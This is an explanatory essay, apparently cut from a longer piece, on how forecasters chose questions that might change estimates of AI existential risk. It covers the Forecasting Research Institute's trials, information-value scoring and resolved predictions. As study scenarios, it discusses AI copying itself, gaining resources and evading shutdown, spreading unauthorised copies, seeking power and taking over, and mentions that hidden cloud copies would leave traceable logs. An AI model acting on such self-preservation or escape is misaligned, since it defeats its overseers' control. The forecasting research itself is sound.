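The evaluators' question has much more detailed rules, but readers can still picture different scenarios. The AI must be able to avoid deactivation outside a controlled environment. One reader of the report wondered whether it would be enough to rent servers from several cloud companies, so that spare copies could take over from a deleted one, or whether the AI would have to break into secure private computing clusters, which the reader thought would take a team of human engineers. A sceptic in the trial noted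 that a model might have the required abilities "only barely", and that the rules don't require it to harm anyone.

The larger claims are also hard to word well. One reader's estimates were close to the concerned group's, except that this reader thought extinction perhaps five times less likely than an extremely bad outcome, and so found the emphasis on extinction confusing and possibly misleading. In the trial, an existential catastrophe meant extinction or a collapse that left the world, for at least a million years, with fewer than a million people or an economy smaller than $1 trillion a year. A permanent AI dictatorship over eight billion people would not count. Even the question about existential catastrophe is therefore a proxy for the outcomes people worry about, and for some people not a very good one. One sceptic lowered an estimate from 0.3% to 0.2% after working out that such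 a small economy would probably mean the deaths of at least 85% of humanity.

Participants also gave the year by which they expected AI to have replaced humans as "the primary force that determines what happens in the future". The median was 2045 in the concerned camp and 2450 among the sceptics. The reader who disliked the emphasis on extinction also asked whether this would include people who follow the advice of AIs that faithfully represent their interests, people who gradually turn themselves into machines, or people who carefully choose AI successors to manage their resources. Someone who counts all three should give a much earlier date than someone who counts only a hostile takeover, so part of the 405-year gap may come from the two camps reading the question differently.

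### Near and objective, or far and relevant

The sooner a question resolves and the more objective it is, the weaker its connection with catastrophe tends to be. A question that resolves in 2030 covers about seven of the 77 years between the trial and 2100, and a great deal could happen in the other 70. The most objective questions also rely on existing measures, such as growth, opinion polls or test scores, few of which were designed to assess AI risk.

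A question closer to the crux usually takes judgement to resolve. In one of the trial's questions, participants forecast whether anyone would build a capable language model that would never describe violence, whatever a user typed. A yes would have reduced the median concerned participant's risk estimate to 8%, compared with about 24% after a no. The question also required the developers to support their claim with robust theoretical reasoning. This condition mattered to several participants because meeting it would mean that researchers had learned how language models work, but it is also the hardest part of the question to judge.

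*AI safety forecasting questions*, a long list from 2023 that Open Philanthropy commissioned, deals with this by proposing a "resolution council", a group that would give its best judgement when no published figure could settle a question. This allows a wider range of questions. For example, the list defines the automation of work by how many fewer hours people would need to produce what they produced in 2023, or a close substitute. By this measure, 95% of the secretarial work of 1960 might count as automated. A council could settle such a question, though it might need to do a small research project.

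A council doesn't help if it knows no more than the forecasters did. One question on the list is about how much of the risk of permanent AI takeover comes from the first training run 100 times the size of GPT-4's. Even if the run took place next year, a council would still have only an opinion about the risk. The list marks the question as unresolvable and suggests using it in unscored exercises.

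It also gives two ways to ask how likely the first model of a given size is to send unauthorised copies of itself across the internet. Forecasters could assume a typical future, with a moderate amount of regulation and safety work. This is easier to think about, but each forecaster will have a different typical future in mind, which brings back Lawsen's problem. Forecasters could instead average over every future they consider possible, which is harder but has a clearer meaning.

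### How the proxies fared

Some near-term questions have now resolved, and AI advanced faster than most forecasters expected. In the 2022 tournament, experts expected an AI to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2030, and superforecasters expected it in 2035. An AI did so in July 2025. Experts had given a gold medal that early a probability of 8.6%, and superforecasters 2.3%, according to *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the tournament's first 38 resolved questions.

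Scores on three other AI benchmarks were also higher than most participants had expected. The experts, who were also more worried about AI, did better than the superforecasters on these four measures. On average, they had given the actual results a 24.6% chance, compared with 9.7% for the superforecasters. But all four measures track the same trend, so they are not independent tests, and forecasters who simply expected faster progress would have beaten others on all of them.

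Across all 38 questions, which also covered subjects such as nuclear weapons and renewable energy, the two groups were about equally accurate. Both expected too much progress in climate technology. For example, superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024 and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Individually, neither experts nor superforecasters did better than a formula that extended the current trend.

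The Forecasting Research Institute also compared participants' accuracy with their views of the long-term risks. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant, so neither side can use the tournament's results as a reason to trust its estimate for 2100. The test wasn't very sensitive, though, since most of the accuracy score came from subjects other than AI, and the result may not hold for the questions that resolve in 2030. One of those questions depends on a single person's judgment. Participants forecast whether Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that AGI exists, and superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%.

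In the 2023 trial, Rosenberg and colleagues asked the more ambitious mathematical question of whether, by 2030, an AI system would be "responsible for" solving the Collatz conjecture, one of Hilbert's unsolved problems or one of the unsolved Millennium Prize problems. The median concerned participant gave this a 10% chance and the median sceptic 20%.

AI has since solved two of the Millennium problems. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) reports that 10,000 AI agents at OpenAI resolved the Navier–Stokes problem, the question of whether the equations for fluid flow can break down. OpenAI announced the result on 8 September 2026. Williams's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026) reports that on 20 November, Levent Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which is also on Hilbert's list. He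 had found the proof with the AI model Claude. Both proofs came in Lean, a language that lets computers check every step.

The wording works well on two hard questions. The first is whether a disproof counts as a solution. The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026) explains that the prize committee poses the problem in four versions, and that OpenAI's system established the two that amount to a disproof. The committee would accept either outcome, so a disproof should count. The second is how much of the work the AI has to do. Alpöge worked with Claude, and a mathematician who had spent nearly a year with Alpöge on problems close to Navier–Stokes questioned whether OpenAI's model had learned from their drafts. But the trial's rules require only that people found the key pieces of a solution by prompting an AI system, not that the AI worked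 alone, so the answer is yes, more than three years early.

The sceptics came closer on this question, although superforecasters, who made up most of their camp, had done worse than experts on the tournament's AI benchmarks. More importantly, neither camp had expected the answer to change its risk estimate much. The concerned camp's median estimate was 20% if the answer was yes and about 24% if it was no, while the sceptics' was 0.12% if yes and 0.10% if no. The 2023 question list seems to reflect a similar view, since it rates the question of when AI would solve a Millennium problem one star out of three for importance.

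People may react differently now that the Riemann hypothesis has been proved. Williams asks whether the proof is a warning sign of dangerously advanced AI, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that such a result would be no evidence about the risk. Asking the trial's 22 participants for new estimates would show whether they had predicted their own reactions correctly.

### Newer questions and questions written by machines

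Rapid progress also makes questions obsolete. A benchmark on which two people expected different results in 2023 is no use once every leading model has a near-perfect score. *AI safety forecasting questions* also warned that scores can rise because a model saw the answers during training. One solution is to keep writing new questions for the same people. In November 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute launched the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, in which 339 experts from computer science, the AI industry, economics and policy answer questions roughly every month. If some questions stay the same between rounds, researchers can see whether people's long-term estimates change when a short-term question resolves, instead of relying on people's predictions about what would change their estimates.

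Language models can help with the writing, most of all at the fifth step, where a human writer runs out of ideas. Someone could give a model the power-seeking question and ask for thirty dull ways it might resolve yes and thirty alarming events that would still leave it at no. Several models could also judge the same invented cases separately, and any case where their answers differed would show where the rules were vague.

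Writing whole sets of questions this way is riskier. A model told to produce hundreds of questions that will resolve within a month will favour share prices, test scores and votes in parliament, because those are easy to check. The questions may have clear rules but the same weakness as the one about 4% growth. A model also shouldn't be the only judge of whether an AI system has misbehaved. However well the questions are worded, someone still has to ask Mei and Jonas what each would believe after a yes and after a no.

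## Choosing the questions that would change estimates most

Mei and Jonas could easily write twenty good questions but have time to investigate only two. To choose, they need to score each question by how likely each answer is and how much it would change someone's estimate. The Forecasting Research Institute uses value of information for a single person and value of discrimination for a pair. The second measures how much the answer should narrow or widen the gap between their estimates.

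### Value of information

The simplest score would be the average change in percentage points, but this treats a move from 0.1% to 1.1% like a move from 50% to 51%. The first makes someone eleven times as worried, and the second hardly matters. The institute therefore uses the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how different two probability distributions are. For someone whose estimate moves from q to p, it is:

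KL(p, q) = p × log(p / q) + (1 − p) × log((1 − p) / (1 − q))

If forecasters are scored by the logarithm of the probability they gave to what happened, the divergence is how much higher someone who now believes p expects to score by forecasting p instead of q. It is zero if the estimate hasn't moved.

Value of information is the average divergence over the two possible answers, weighted by how likely the person thinks each answer is:

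Value of information = P(C) × KL(P(U | C), P(U)) + P(not C) × KL(P(U | not C), P(U))

Rosenberg and colleagues give the example of someone who puts the risk of catastrophe at 20%. She sees a 35% chance that by 2030 an AI will show that it can copy itself and avoid shutdown, and she would then put the risk at 28%. By the branch rule, her estimate if this doesn't happen must be 15.7%. With logarithms to base 10, the calculation is:

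1. After a yes: 0.28 × log(0.28 / 0.20) + 0.72 × log(0.72 / 0.80) = 0.04092 − 0.03295 = 0.00797
2. After a no: 0.157 × log(0.157 / 0.20) + 0.843 × log(0.843 / 0.80) = −0.01653 + 0.01920 = 0.00267 (using the unrounded estimate)
3. Weighted average: 0.35 × 0.00797 + 0.65 × 0.00267 = 0.0045

The figure 0.0045 means little until we compare it with the best possible question, which would reveal whether the catastrophe happens. She thinks there is a 20% chance that such a question would send her to 100% and an 80% chance that it would send her to zero. Its value is the entropy of her present estimate, a measure of how uncertain she is:

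−0.20 × log(0.20) − 0.80 × log(0.80) = 0.217

Dividing 0.0045 by 0.217 gives 2.08%, the question's percent of maximum, so she expects the answer to remove about a fiftieth of her uncertainty. A different logarithm base would change 0.0045 and 0.217 but not the percentage.

Dividing by each person's maximum matters when comparing a sceptic with someone who is worried. Rosenberg and colleagues chose a logarithmic measure because they think a move from 0.1% to 0.2% is often more significant than one from 15% to 18%. The second move is 30 times as large in percentage points, and its divergence is still nearly nine times as large. Dividing by the maximum reverses the order, making the first move count for about six times as much as the second.

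In decision theory, value of information usually means how much an answer would improve a decision. The institute's version measures only how much an answer would change beliefs. Ana supports licensing whenever she thinks the risk is above 10%, so a question that would leave her at either 12% or 30% could score well even though she would support licensing either way.

### Value of discrimination

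For a pair, Rosenberg and colleagues start by measuring the present gap. They ask how much each person's logarithmic score would improve by adopting the other's estimate if the other were right, and add the two improvements. For a yes-or-no question, the sum simplifies to:

Gap = (p − q) × log(odds of p / odds of q)

The value of discrimination is the current gap minus the expected gap once the answer is known. Calculating the expected gap requires a single probability for C, but the two people may disagree about it. The compromise is to take the geometric mean of their odds, which is the square root of the two odds multiplied together, and convert it back into a probability. A probability p has odds of p / (1 − p).

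Ana's three friends from the first section have the same overall estimate, so her gap with each of them is the same, but C differs greatly between the three pairs.

| Ana and... | Compromise chance of C | Gap now | Gap if C is true | Gap if C is false | Expected gap | Value of discrimination | Percent of maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ben | 10.3% | 0.0430 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.0430 | 100% |
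| Dan | 17.9% | 0.0430 | 0.0852 | 0.0002 | 0.0155 | 0.0275 | 64% |
| Carla | 30% | 0.0430 | 0.2696 | 0 | 0.0809 | −0.0379 | −88% |

The maximum score is the present gap, since a question can't do more than close it. C would close the gap between Ana and Ben. For Ana and Carla, the score is negative, so they should expect to disagree more after the answer than they do now. Rosenberg and colleagues call a question with a positive score a convergent crux and one with a negative score a divergent crux.

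The score is negative because Ana and Carla give C the same probability. A coherent person expects their later estimate to equal today's on average. If two people also agree on how likely each answer is, the expected difference between their estimates can't shrink. In percentage points, Ana and Carla's expected gap is 0.30 × 31.5 + 0.70 × 0 = 9.45, the same as today. The logarithmic measure counts one large gap as worse than several small ones, so by that measure the expected gap grows. So people who hope to converge should look for questions whose answers they predict differently.

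A divergent crux can still be worth knowing about. If C comes true, Ana and Carla will need to discuss what it means, and they might prefer to do so before 2030.

The compromise probability can be far from what either person believes. In another example from Rosenberg and colleagues, one person is 99% sure that AGI will arrive and the other is 99% sure that it won't. Their gap is 1.28, which would vanish if AGI arrived and grow to about 1.53 if it didn't. The compromise probability is 50%, so the value of discrimination is about 0.52, or 40% of the maximum. Yet the first person expects the gap to nearly disappear, and the second expects it to grow.

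It may be more useful to calculate how much each person expects the other to learn. Ben gives C only a 3% chance, so he expects to learn little. If we keep the estimates he would hold after a yes or a no but weight them by Ana's 30% chance of a yes, the value of information rises more than ninefold. Ana sees a much higher chance than Ben does that the answer will surprise him, and they could bet on it.

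### How far a sceptic can expect to move

Carlsmith's limit on how far someone at 1% can expect to move applies from any starting point. The probability a person gives to their estimate ever reaching some level b can't coherently exceed their current estimate divided by b. For example, someone at 0.1% can coherently give at most a 10% chance to ever reaching 1%, and at most a 1% chance to ever reaching 10%.

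Even those figures are generous, because they assume the estimate falls to zero in every other case. If it fell to 0.05% instead, the chance of reaching 1% would be only about 5%.

If an interviewer accepts only events that are at least 10% likely, none of them can coherently raise a 0.1% estimate more than tenfold, to 1%. Sceptics who can't name a likely event that would alarm them are therefore not being stubborn. A likely event could move a 20% estimate much further, particularly downward. Someone with that estimate could coherently give up to an 84% chance of later being at 5% or below, so it makes sense to ask worried people what would reassure them.

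A sceptic might find it easier to answer the question in reverse: if AI does cause a catastrophe, how likely is it that this event happened first? Suppose a sceptic who puts the risk at 0.1% answers 50%, and gives the event itself a 5% chance. By Bayes' rule, their risk estimate rises to 1% if the event happens and falls to about 0.05% if it doesn't. The question scores 10.5% of the maximum, about five times what the earlier question scored for the person at 20%. Looking only for large changes in percentage points would miss it, because even a yes leaves the sceptic's estimate at only 1%.

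One sceptic in the 22-person trial noticed the limit without prompting. This participant had put the risk at 0.000001% and said on a call that there was perhaps a 50% chance that events in the next seven years would change the estimate, almost certainly upwards. Someone who expects their estimate to rise should already have raised it, so the participant raised theirs tenfold. A 50% chance that an estimate will at least double is coherent only if it would otherwise fall to zero.

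### The conditional trees study

McCaslin and colleagues interviewed people who had thought hard about AI risk to find questions with a high value of information. They used conditional trees, which are simplified belief networks in which events at successive dates lead to an ultimate question. Their ultimate question was whether AI would cause the world's population to fall below 5,000 before 2100.

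The researchers found the 21 experts through their funders and their own contacts. Thirteen of the experts put the risk above 10% and only one put it below 1%, so the researchers chose three superforecasters with lower estimates to add some balance. Each interview lasted about an hour:

1. The interviewer explained conditional trees, which took about ten minutes, and offered $1,000 to anyone whose interview produced one of the best questions.
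2. The interviewee estimated the risk of extinction and described the main forces behind it.
3. They brainstormed events that might happen by the first date, usually 2030, and would raise their estimate a lot.
4. They chose the best event, or joined several with "and" or "or", added detail, and gave a new estimate on the supposition that it had happened.
5. They repeated the exercise for two later dates, by default 2050 and 2070, following a path of increasingly strong warning signs.

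Interviewees who began with a very high estimate sometimes looked for reassuring events instead. Several experts said that working through successive dates made them think in new ways. But interviewees tended to propose dramatic, unlikely events, and a few, mostly older professors, would not keep to the format. The researchers also regretted not asking for the probability of each event, which is needed to calculate the value of information.

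A separate team, rather than the interviewees, wrote the precise questions, and sometimes relaxed a threshold so that the answer wouldn't be obvious in advance. For example, one expert worried that AI would prevent people from controlling some important part of their lives. The team listed several ways this could happen by 2030, including AI systems preventing at least 5% of a country's voting-age citizens from taking part in a national election, or denying at least 1% of a population access to much of their money for a year.

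The interviews produced 75 questions, too many for anyone to consider carefully. Eight superforecasters, all of whom put the risk below 1%, spent about a minute on each, while five people who knew the concerned experts well guessed how those experts would rate them. Eleven questions from the interviews passed this screening, and the researchers later brought back two more. The superforecasters then spent about 20 minutes on each of the 13. Eleven concerned experts also took part, but each answered only three or six questions, so most questions had four to six expert ratings.

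For comparison, the superforecasters rated ten popular AI questions from the forecasting platforms Metaculus and Manifold. Nine of the 13 interview questions scored higher than all ten popular ones. Among questions resolving by 2030, the interview questions were nine times as informative on average (p = .025). Among those resolving later, they were eleven times as informative, but the difference wasn't statistically significant (p = .10).

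| Question | Resolves by | Superforecasters: percent of maximum | Experts: percent of maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI unintentionally kills over a million people, and the response does little to prevent a repeat | 2050 | 6.34% | not asked |
| AI shuts many people out of banking, voting, travel, the internet, housing or jobs | 2030 | 3.55% | 1.26% |
| Revenue from deep learning doubles every two years | 2030 | 1.68% | 0.64% |
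| Developers try to disable an expensive AI after it seeks power | 2050 | 1.59% | 3.00% |
| Experts say extinction-level pathogens are possible and will be cheap to make | 2030 | 1.37% | 0.18% |
| Spending on AI computing is high, alignment looks very hard, and politicians pay too little attention | 2070 | 0.54% | 10.19% |
| No AI is both highly capable and aligned | 2070 | 0.37% | 14.71% |
| A machine matches human experts in a broad exam (platform question) | 2040 | 0.14% | 4.19% |

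The experts' best question was of almost no use to the superforecasters, and the two groups may have interpreted it differently. If no aligned AGI existed by 2070, the experts' estimates would rise by half on average, while the superforecasters' would fall by a fifth. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that the superforecasters took the absence of aligned AGI as a sign that nobody had built any AGI.

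The experts also found later questions much more informative than those resolving by 2030 (an average of 5.9% of the maximum, compared with 0.63%). This makes it harder to settle the debate soon, although the comparison is based on very few people.

The interviews covered subjects that the platforms had neglected. Harm caused by AI accounted for about 20% of the topic labels on the interview questions, compared with 7% on the platforms, and alignment accounted for 20%, compared with 12%. One researcher checked 31 alignment ideas from the interviews and found that existing platform questions fully or mostly captured only two of them.

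### Testing combinations of questions

Scores for separate questions can't just be added together, because two answers may provide much the same information, or each may matter more given the other. McCaslin and colleagues therefore took four of the superforecasters' best questions, on exclusion from services, pathogens, mass deaths and power-seeking, and listed all 16 combinations of answers. Seven superforecasters estimated how likely each combination was and what the risk of extinction would then be.

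A yes to all four questions would multiply the group's estimate by 10.7, and a no to all four would cut it to about 0.3 times its current value. The group gave a 2.82% chance of a yes to both the pathogen and the mass-death questions, which would raise its estimate from 0.94% to 6.21%. Multiplying 2.82% by 6.21% gives about 0.18%, so futures where both events happen account for nearly a fifth of the group's current estimate.

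The starting figure of 0.94% was surprisingly high, because the group's average in the main survey had been 0.25%. Between July 2023 and the spring of 2024, one superforecaster had raised their estimate from 0.1% to 0.4% and another from 1% to 4.2%. The researchers couldn't tell whether the news or thinking through scenarios had changed the forecasters' minds.

### How much weight the ranking can bear

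A single superforecaster accounts for most of the second-highest score in the table. This person put the risk at 0.1%, gave the exclusion of people from services only a 0.5% chance, and would have raised the risk estimate to 10% if it happened. This person's score was 25% of the maximum. The other seven scored about 0.5% on average, and three of them wouldn't have changed their estimates at all.

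The 25% is arithmetically correct. Half of this person's total risk lay in futures where the event happened (0.5% × 10% = 0.05%), so the event was a very specific warning sign. What earlier sections called a red flag can therefore score well on percent of maximum, provided that enough of the person's risk lies in futures where it happens. But the person put the chance of a no at 199 in 200, and a no would only halve the estimate. Without this one answer, the ninefold advantage over platform questions would shrink to roughly sixfold.

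The comparison also favoured the interviews because most of the 13 interview questions had passed a filter for informativeness, while the researchers chose the platform questions mainly for popularity. As a check, they included two interview questions picked at random from the bottom half of the ratings. These scored 0.02% and 0.26%, averaging 0.14%, while the ten platform questions averaged 0.12%. So the filtering may have contributed as much as the interviews to the higher scores. A fairer experiment would put several hundred platform questions through the same filter and compare those that passed with the interview questions.

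The superforecasters' ratings weren't very stable either. For questions resolving by 2030, their one-minute ratings had almost no correlation (0.03) with their 20-minute ratings two months later. Everyone gave the question about deep learning revenue a zero in the one-minute round, but it later ranked second among the 2030 questions. The researchers finished rewording some questions between the two rounds, which may explain part of the change.

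The 0.99 correlation for later dates is less reassuring than it looks, because one person's extreme answer gave the question about mass deaths a high score both times. For most of the other questions, the correlation was between 0.1 and 0.4. The published scores come from the longer round, so the snap forecasts affected only which questions reached it. Questions that needed more than a minute's thought might have been screened out.

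None of the differences between individual questions was statistically significant in either group. The superforecasters were all sceptics and the experts were all concerned, so the study can't show whether a preference came from someone's view of the risk or from their training as a forecaster. The eight superforecasters had also just spent weeks debating AI risk with concerned experts in the 22-person trial, which makes them unusual even among superforecasters.

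Small samples can change the direction of a result as well as its size. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary asked why a warning shot would make experts more worried, since it might frighten governments into acting. The researchers replied that only four to six experts had rated each question, and that concerned participants in the trial had expected a deadlier kind of warning shot to lower the risk. The results may differ because people expect governments to respond to deaths but not to frozen bank accounts, or because so few experts rated each question that another group might have answered differently.

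The process took a lot of work because the researchers had to conduct interviews, write questions and persuade people to rate them. Experts were much less willing to rate questions than to talk. The researchers suggest holding shorter interviews, writing only one or two questions from each, and using language models or paid crowdworkers for some of the writing and filtering. For Mei and Jonas, a spreadsheet with the formulas and an afternoon of honest guesses would probably be enough.

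### Do people know what would change their minds?

Both scores depend on people's predictions of their own reactions. Someone who says that a yes would take them from 20% to 28% might actually move to 50% or stay at 20%. The software in the conditional trees study could catch answers that broke the branch rule, and forecasters often needed to correct theirs, but it couldn't check whether a coherent answer was true. The raters also never stated what they would believe after a no. The researchers calculated that from the other figures, so any error in the estimate after a yes also affected the estimate after a no.

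*Contingent Belief Updating*, an experimental economics paper by Aina, Amelio and Brütt, takes as its benchmark that what people say they would believe after a piece of news should, in principle, match what they believe once they receive it. The December 2024 version reports that thinking through hypothetical news led people to depart significantly from Bayes' rule. They treated hypothetical news as less informative than they should have, and they had trouble with asymmetric signals, which make the possible outcomes harder to compare.

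If forecasters on AI risk behave the same way, they will tend to understate how much an answer would move them, and the published values of information will be too low. If this shrank every score equally, it would have little effect on the choice between questions. The difficulty with asymmetric signals is more worrying because it could also make the ranking wrong. Many questions about AI risk are lopsided. A million deaths would be strong evidence for a sceptic, while another year without them would be almost none. But the experiment was about belief updating in general, and estimates of human extinction may go wrong in other ways.

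The direct test is to wait for the questions to resolve and ask the same people again, which McCaslin and colleagues propose doing from 2030. In August 2024 they also put four of their best questions on Metaculus, each paired with the question about extinction, so that a larger crowd could give conditional forecasts. More forecasters would help with the small samples, but the added forecasters would also be predicting their own reactions.

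The follow-up will need careful interpretation, because by 2030 each person will have learned much more than the answer to one question. A sceptic who predicted 0.3% and ends up at 2% may still have predicted the effect of that answer correctly. If the predictions were sound, the errors should roughly cancel out over many people and questions, though a surprising decade for AI could push everyone's estimates in the same direction. Asking for estimates the week before and the week after each question resolves would separate the effect of the answer from that of most other news. This would work best for questions whose answers arrive suddenly, because a forecaster who has watched AI revenue climb for six years will have done most of their updating before the deadline.

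## A trial with 22 forecasters and experts who disagreed

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute paid 22 people who disagreed strongly about AI risk to find out why they disagreed. The trial was an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together and agree beforehand what evidence would change each of their views. It followed the institute's 2022 tournament. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that after four months of discussion in that tournament, neither experts nor superforecasters had materially changed the other side's views. The blogger Scott Alexander suspected that many participants were new to the arguments about AI and couldn't absorb them in a couple of months while also discussing a dozen other questions. Participants in the new trial had eight weeks for AI alone.

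### Who took part and what they did

Rosenberg and colleagues chose 11 sceptics from the tournament: nine superforecasters and two experts. All had put the chance of AI-caused extinction by 2100 below 1%, and they stood out for their well-argued forecasts and willingness to cooperate. For the concerned camp, the researchers wanted 11 people likely to put the risk above 10%, and began by asking staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the trial, for recommendations. The people they recruited were AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew a lot about AI. Three of the 11 turned out to put the risk at 10% or less.

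The ultimate question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. An existential catastrophe meant extinction or a near-total collapse lasting at least a million years. AI would count as the cause if more than 80% of a panel of Open Philanthropy researchers believed the catastrophe wouldn't have happened without AI developed after 2022.

The sceptics prepared by reading a series of essays on AI by Holden Karnofsky, a founder of Open Philanthropy, and most attended three question-and-answer sessions with people who worked on AI risk. Both camps then argued on a private forum. Every two weeks, each participant also had a video call with an opponent, in which they summarised each other's views before looking for cruxes. The researchers moderated about 35 of these one-hour calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

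Participants and researchers came up with about 250 ideas for cruxes. Every two weeks, the researchers turned about 11 of the most promising into forecasting questions, and participants spent around ten minutes on each. Participants answered 33 of these questions in all, and spent about an hour on each of four others. For every question, they estimated the chance of a yes and the risk of catastrophe after a yes. The researchers used the branch rule to calculate the risk after a no.

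### Who changed their estimates

The concerned camp's median fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' median rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. At the end, the concerned median was still about 167 times the sceptical one.

The debate contributed little even to this small convergence. The concerned group's median would have stayed at 25% if one person had not moved from 25% to 20%. That person said they lowered their forecast because the right people had begun to take AI risk more seriously than expected. GPT-4 had come out in March, and during the trial leading AI researchers and executives signed a public statement about the risk of extinction.

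Six of the 11 concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised them.

| Estimate before and after | Reason given |
|---|---|
| 65% to 55% | AI might take over without causing extinction |
| 60% to 30% | Public concern made a slowdown more likely |
| 25% to 20% | People were taking the risk more seriously than expected |
| 22.9% to 17.5% | Early humans' effect on related species was less bleak than they had thought |
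| 21% to 18% | They had not previously considered regulation |
| 4% to 2.4% | None |

These reductions total 55 percentage points, and 35 of them came from the two people who cited the public reaction. The participant who went from 65% to 55% had been influenced by the discussions, but hadn't become much more optimistic. This person now gave a 10% chance to an AI takeover that humans survive, which might not count as an existential catastrophe under the definition.

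The sceptics' median hardly moved, but arguments had more effect on some of them. Five raised their estimates, four lowered them, one made no change and one corrected a typing error. One went from 0.4% to 1.1% after considering that conflict might arise in a period when AI systems have growing control over people but are not yet clearly superior. Another doubled an estimate of 0.1%, partly after learning how worried some AI developers were. A third lowered a direct estimate from 0.2% to 0.1% after assigning probabilities to Carlsmith's series of premises, which multiplied to about a hundredth of the original estimate.

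One sceptic's estimate started at 3%, rose after a discussion of whether AI systems would converge on dangerous subgoals, then fell to 2% after the trial. This sceptic expected AI to stagnate because regulation and secrecy would slow the open-source work behind recent advances. The prospect of regulation also reassured some of the concerned participants, who thought it would make AI safer.

### The question that would narrow the gap most

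The best shared question was whether an evaluator such as METR would find by 2030 that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and evade shutdown. Rosenberg and colleagues compared each of the 11 sceptics with each of the 11 concerned participants, making 121 pairs. Of these pairs, 49 could expect one of two versions of this question to narrow their disagreement more than any other question would. The next best question, about AI writing and releasing better AI software without permission, ranked first for only seven pairs.

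The researchers illustrated the effect with the median pair, a concerned participant they called Yael and a sceptic they called Blake. (All the participants' names are aliases.)

| | Chance of yes | Risk now | Risk after yes | Risk after no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yael | 31.5% | 22.9% | 30.5% | 19.4% |
| Blake | 15% | 0.20% | 0.22% | 0.196% |
| Gap in percentage points | | 22.7 | 30.3 | 19.2 |

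The compromise between their chances of a yes is 22.2%. Rosenberg and colleagues report an expected gap of 21.48 points, a reduction of 5.35%, but they seem to have applied a percentage from their logarithmic measure to a gap in percentage points. Weighting the last two gaps in the table by the compromise chance gives about 21.7 points, so the best question in the trial should bring this pair about 1 point closer.

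Yael and Blake would also converge only if the answer is no. A yes would widen the gap, because Yael would become much more worried and Blake hardly at all. The expected gap stays the same as today's if Yael's 31.5% is the right chance of a yes, and falls to about 20.9 points if Blake's 15% is right. The expected convergence therefore comes from Blake's higher estimate of the chance of a no, which would reassure Yael.

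Blake's 15% was high for a sceptic (the median was 1%) because Blake thought evaluators might be able to pressure a model into behaviour that they would count as a yes. Blake wasn't very worried about models doing such things unprompted in the real world, and would have given a far lower estimate for that.

Other participants would react much more strongly, and not always in the same direction. Kim, a sceptic, would go from 0.02% to 5% after a yes, because even if most AI systems were safe, one mistake or one angry person might release a self-copying program that nobody could find. Ume, a concerned participant, would drop from 60% to 3%. Ume doubted that anyone would test a dangerous system in such an open environment, and thought a system that openly showed all three abilities would probably share human goals. After a yes, eight of the concerned participants would become more worried and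 three would become less worried.

AI agents have become much better at long software tasks since 2023, so at least the first two abilities look closer than they did then. But the question resolves yes only if an evaluator concludes that leading models have all three, in the real world or in tests that closely simulate it. Two of the concerned participants who gave low chances thought evading deactivation would be the hardest part. One of them pointed out that hidden copies on cloud servers would leave logs that people could use to trace them.

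### Why each camp's best question was about its own side

The table shows how much the median member of each camp expected to learn from some of the questions. The last column shows the expected change in the median pair's disagreement on the logarithmic measure. A minus sign means the gap is expected to widen.

| By 2030, will... | Concerned: percent of maximum | Sceptics: percent of maximum | Expected narrowing of the gap |
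|---|---|---|---|
| three of five named alignment researchers say their risk estimate has halved? | 2.43% | 0% | −10.33% |
| two major powers be officially at war for at least a year? | 2.04% | 0% | 2.11% |
| most people who have thought carefully about it accept a theoretical solution to alignment? | 1.51% | 0.01% | −1.95% |
| an evaluator find that AI can copy itself, gain resources and evade shutdown? | 1.35% | 0.90% | 5.35% |
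| the median superforecaster put AI extinction at 5% or more? | 0.43% | 1.15% | 0.57% |
| top superforecasters be 90% sure that a technology able to cause extinction will exist by 2100? | 0% | 0.45% | 0% |

Rosenberg and colleagues conclude that the two camps' top questions don't overlap, apart from each camp's interest in its own peers. The concerned camp mostly wanted to know about alignment, while the sceptics wanted to know about lethal technology and AI systems actually seeking power. But they ranked the questions by absolute value of information, which gives more weight to sceptics with relatively high estimates. The evaluator question ranks second for the sceptics by percent of maximum, so the camps have at least one important question in common.

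The concerned camp's best question was whether at least three of five alignment researchers (Paul Christiano, Nate Soares, Neel Nanda, Richard Ngo and Rohin Shah) would become much less worried. The sceptics' best question was whether superforecasters would become much more worried. The researchers who ran the trial think participants were more likely to be treating a change of mind as evidence than simply following their friends. If people whose judgement you trust halve their estimates by 2030, they have probably seen something that would persuade you too, even if you can't guess now what it will be.

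Another, simpler cause of the sceptics' result is that they were partly predicting their own opinions. Nine of the 11 were superforecasters who had taken part in the tournament, and the question was about what those superforecasters would believe in 2030.

Neither camp trusted the other's experts as much as its own. Of the nine sceptics who answered the question about whether alignment researchers would become less worried, seven wouldn't change their estimates either way. One explained that these researchers seemed to think very differently, so if they weren't convincing now, there was little reason to follow them later. Learning the answer would therefore tend to push people further apart. Riley, a concerned participant at 30%, would fall to 15% if the researchers became less worried and rise to 33.8% if they didn't. Claire, a sceptic, wouldn't change her estimate. Both thought the researchers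 were unlikely to become less worried, so the gap between their estimates should grow from 30 points to about 33.

A question about peers' opinions doesn't help guide research unless someone also asks what would change the peers' minds, because it combines every discovery that might persuade them into a single yes or no. A concerned participant who finds Christiano's opinion informative could ask him for his cruxes and forecast those instead.

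The ranking of the top questions is more reliable than the rest. The researchers repeatedly resampled their 22 participants at random to see whether the order would change. The question about alignment researchers stayed near the top for the concerned camp, and the one about superforecasters ranked above each of the others in about 75% of the sceptics' samples. Much of the order further down the sceptics' list was noise. The superforecaster question also had a weakness, because the researchers had to discard four sets of answers to it that were inconsistent or highly implausible. They discarded only 13 of 647 sets across the whole trial.

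### Why growth and politicisation scored zero

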